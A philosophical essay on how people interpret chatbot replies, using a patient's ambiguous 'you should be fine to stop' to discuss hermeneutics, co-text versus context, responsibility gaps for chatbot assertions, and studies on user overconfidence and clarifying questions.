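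To test whether a person and a model can reach the same understanding, Poelitz and colleagues had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner could see a pattern of four pieces, and the other had to build it by choosing from 24 pieces, many of them similar. Like human pairs, these pairs succeeded more often when the partner giving instructions could also see the other's progress. People who repeatedly describe odd shapes to each other settle on short names for them and get faster, but these pairs didn't improve significantly over four puzzles, even though the same pieces kept returning. Human pairs also talk more to compensate when they can't see each other's work, but these pairs used about the same number of words either way. With 20 people in each condition, the study could have missed modest effects, and GPT-4.1 is well behind current models.

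These results limit what an interpreter can infer when a model doesn't ask a question. If a physiotherapist doesn't ask which tablets his patient is taking, he presumably thinks he knows or thinks it doesn't matter. The models in these studies usually went ahead without asking, even when a request was badly incomplete. So when the chatbot didn't ask the woman about her tablets, that was very weak evidence that it had taken them into account.

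### A world, a community and a tradition

Some philosophers think the problem is more fundamental than a shortage of questions. Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900–2002), who took hermeneutics in a new direction after Dilthey, held that nobody reads from a neutral position. A reader brings assumptions inherited from her community's past. She needs them to understand a text at all, although the text may lead her to revise them. Gadamer called this meeting of reader and text a fusion of horizons, where a horizon is roughly what someone can see from her place in history.

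*Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) describes the philosopher Pinell's argument that language models, however fluent, have not acquired natural language because they lack a grounding in the world, genuine understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition. People who say "you should be fine" have hurt themselves, rested too long or not long enough, and listened to other people's advice about it. On Pinell's view, the phrase belongs to that shared life, which a model has not taken part in.

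"Genuine understanding" comes close to restating the conclusion, at least in Razeghi's summary, so the argument has to rest on the world, the community and the tradition. Models do differ from people in these respects, but it is less clear that the differences prevent a reader from interpreting what a model writes.

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Christoph Durt distinguishes co-text from context. Co-text is the text around a word. Context is everything that bears on what the word means, including the situation, the purpose of the conversation, and the reader's own experience. Durt argues that models work only with co-text. He discusses the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has never seen one can learn a good deal from being told that it is like an oboe, but Durt thinks this is because she already knows what it is to play and listen to music.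 Someone who knew only how "shehnai" relates to other words, and didn't understand any of those words, would learn nothing about its meaning.

Durt thinks the right question is how far co-text can make up for missing context. He thinks it can do so remarkably well, because the patterns in writing come from people using words in real situations. For the woman with the sore knee, "ten days" and "tablets" are co-text, while the packet on her kitchen table is context. If she types out the label, some of the context becomes co-text. But she can't type out everything, and she may not know which details matter.

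Durt also claims that adding cameras and motors to a model would make no fundamental difference, because their signals would only be more data. This seems too quick, since a person's eyes and ears also send signals to her brain, so arriving as a signal can't stop something from being context. His remarks about babies suggest a better reason. Other people's behaviour matters to a baby before she knows any words, and he could argue that nothing matters to a model in that way. But that claim is about needs and interests, so he would have to defend it separately from the claim about data.

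The way models learn partly answers the community objection. Their training text records how communities use words, which is why some externalists think a model's words can refer to things. Models also influence how communities use language. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, cite estimates that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that by the end of that year about 14 per cent of the text of United Nations press releases had been written with their help. Models' sentences therefore circulate among English speakers, who reuse some of the phrases and drop others. Liapis and Panagopoulos don't think this gives a model any authority over what words mean, since people and institutions still decide what to keep.

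Still, members of a community can hold one another to its habits, and circulation alone doesn't provide that. The training text also comes from many communities. "Quite good" is usually faint praise in Britain and real praise in the United States, so a reader in Leeds can't assume that a chatbot that calls her progress "quite good" uses the phrase as her neighbours would.

A long conversation can supply some of the missing shared background. Poelitz and colleagues mention recent studies in which people and models came to use the same expressions for the same objects, but warn that a model could do this just by repeating earlier words. Their puzzle is a better test because a partner who has only copied the phrase "the spiral" will sometimes pick up the wrong piece.

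Any system that acts has the same advantage. Suppose the chatbot also manages the woman's phone reminders. After telling her she should be fine to stop, it deletes the reminder for the exercises and leaves the one for the tablets. This gives her evidence about how to take its advice that she couldn't have got from the sentence. If she restores the reminder and the chatbot leaves it alone from then on, she can also see that her correction had an effect. These actions don't give the chatbot a tradition, but they help her check that she and the chatbot are talking about the same thing, as people do by using the world they share.

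Written texts pose a different difficulty for the objection. The French philosopher Paul Ricœur (1913–2005) argued that writing frees a text from its author's intentions and from the situation in which it was written, so readers can interpret it in circumstances the author never imagined. If people can interpret a law or a poem this way, they can presumably interpret a chatbot's reply too.

The comparison is better for some outputs than for others. Readers can understand a poem or a general explanation of how knees heal without knowing its original setting, but not "You should be fine to stop now", because what "you", "stop" and "now" refer to depends on the situation. Anyone who found that sentence in an old letter would know that there had been a patient, an illness and a date, and could search for them. Razeghi reports a remark by Maciag, another writer on hermeneutics, that artificial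 text "changes or even excludes the institution of context". For the chatbot's reply, there may never have been a fact about what she was to stop, so she might not find one even with complete records.

### Who answers for the advice

When a physiotherapist tells a patient that she should be fine, he owes it to her in particular to have good grounds. Löhr argues that assertions and promises normally create such directed obligations, which one person owes to another and not to the public at large. If a chatbot wrongly says that a film starts at eight, the user feels entitled to complain, but Löhr thinks there may be nobody who owes her an answer. He calls this a speech act responsibility gap. Speech acts are things we do by speaking, such as asserting or promising.

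Several of the philosophers Löhr discusses treat the chatbot as a proxy that delivers assertions made by a company or its engineers. Löhr accepts this for purchases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you the apology. But he denies that it works for most conversation with more advanced systems. In one of his examples, a future Alexa that is still learning its owner's habits doesn't turn the oven on at six as she asked. Löhr concludes that Amazon isn't responsible for her cold dinner, because it had warned her that the device would make mistakes while it learned, nobody at the company could have predicted this one, and the device isn't defective.

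That conclusion relies too heavily on the word "predicted". A museum can't predict every sentence its desk clerk will say, but a caller who makes a wasted journey because of the clerk's mistake can reasonably expect the museum to apologize. The museum put the clerk there to answer questions, which seems enough to justify that expectation. Löhr's example also depends on a product that keeps learning after it is sold. If a chatbot's weights stay fixed while it talks to people, the company that tested and released it has less of an excuse.

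Even so, a company may refuse to take responsibility for individual replies, and then the gap exists in practice. Löhr thinks we must either broaden our idea of responsibility to include chatbots or deny that they perform speech acts. He prefers to broaden it, because he thinks we would otherwise have no language for describing what chatbots do.

Broadening it won't be easy. Löhr quotes Butlin and Viebahn, who argue that people who make false assertions lose credibility, and that this loss works as a sanction only if it is bad for them. Nothing is bad for the systems they consider. A chatbot can print an apology, but it gives up nothing. Denying that chatbots assert things also creates fewer problems than Löhr suggests. We can call a chatbot's output false without saying that anyone asserted it or was lying, mistaken or careless, as we can with an actor's line on stage.

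The woman can also get round the problem by showing the reply to a pharmacist. If he says, "Yes, you can stop the tablets," somebody has asserted it. She knows which reading he had in mind, because he stated it, and she can go back to him if he was wrong.

### What readers add

People readily see intentions, even in moving shapes. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, which Freire and colleagues describe, people who watched a short film of moving triangles and circles reported a chase, a fight and an escape. The habit of reading understanding into a program is called the ELIZA effect, after a simple chatbot from the 1960s that made a strong impression on its users. Freire and colleagues suggest that people may do this even when they know they are talking to a computer. The word "says" in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" may also lead a reader to picture someone speaking.

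Readers can also misjudge a model's confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' explanations. People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't improve the answers. The gap narrowed when the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the models' confidence. A reader who takes "you should be fine" as a considered medical judgement may be making the same mistake, even though the text is much shorter.

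*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers would be safer if chatbots asked more questions. In the study, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before they saw its recommendation. Each reply combined paragraphs that language models had generated in advance, and two of the three replies that each person saw broke one of the stated requirements. For example, someone who needed a lock installed within a week and preferred to fit it herself might be offered a lock that she could fit herself but that would take two weeks to arrive.

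People who had answered the questions felt that the assistant understood them better. They also spent less time reading its reply, 55 seconds on average compared with 81.

| Replies accepted without changes | No questions first | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that met every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Replies that broke one requirement | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people more willing to accept both good and bad replies, but hardly any better at telling them apart. Some of this increase was reasonable, because people who answered questions got recommendations that suited their preferences, while the others got a random choice and had more to object to. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the faulty paragraphs, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

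Within the group that answered questions, people named the error in 23 per cent of replies when it was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, and in 37 per cent when it was elsewhere. This difference is harder to explain away. People seem to have taken a question about fitting the lock as a sign that the assistant had dealt properly with everything to do with fitting it. When a person asks a good question, it often is such a sign. So if the chatbot had asked the woman, "Do the tablets upset your stomach?" before telling her she should be fine to stop, she might have been more likely to believe that it had checked how long she was supposed to take them.

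People may also correct a chatbot less than they would a person. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed they were talking to an AI. That study is old, and in the logs, users now often correct chatbots. But a reader who overestimates how much a chatbot understands and asks it too few questions will find its vague replies clearer than they are.

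### Checking a reading before acting on it

The woman can begin by opening a new conversation, repeating her first message, and adding the missing context: "The tablets are antibiotics, and the doctor prescribed fourteen days of them." If the chatbot now tells her to finish the tablets, the original reply didn't account for something that matters, and she shouldn't treat it as advice about her tablets. If it gives the same reply whatever she adds, it is probably producing a stock phrase. Because replies vary by chance, she should try each version a few times, including one with an irrelevant addition, such as the name of her dog.

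Asking "Did you mean the tablets?" in the original conversation is worthwhile because the answer gives her a clearer statement to check. But a model's explanation of an earlier output can be made up, so "Yes, I meant the tablets" doesn't show that the first reply was about them. A physiotherapist's answer to the same question would normally settle what he had meant.

She can also show the exchange to different readers, such as a runner, a nurse and a friend who knows nothing about her knee. Before they compare answers, each can write down what they think the reply means she should stop. If they disagree, the words and the conversation haven't settled what the reply means, and her own first impression deserves no special weight. Several valid readings may be welcome in a poem, but she has to decide whether to take a tablet.

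Razeghi recommends building this kind of disagreement into how people use models. A user should state what sources and limits apply, ask for alternative readings side by side, and ask which passages support each one. This guards against what Razeghi calls interpretive misplacement, which is treating a fluent output as having a settled meaning when nobody has said what it is based on. The method would suit a lawyer asking about a contract. But because one model writes all the alternatives, an assumption it makes in every version won't show up as a disagreement. Human readers with different backgrounds are more likely to notice it.

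Finally, she can ask what would count as a misreading. Reading the reply as advice to carry on with everything would be wrong, because it contains the word "stop". It is harder to say what would disprove the claim that it was about the exercises only. Evidence might come from an earlier message, a deleted reminder, or the same distinction appearing every time she reruns the conversation. Researchers with access to the model might find that its state at the word "stop" responded to the exercises and not to the tablets. Without such evidence, she has no grounds for calling either reading a mistake, so she shouldn't tell her doctor that the chatbot advised her to stop the tablets. She should say that it told her she could stop but didn't specify what.
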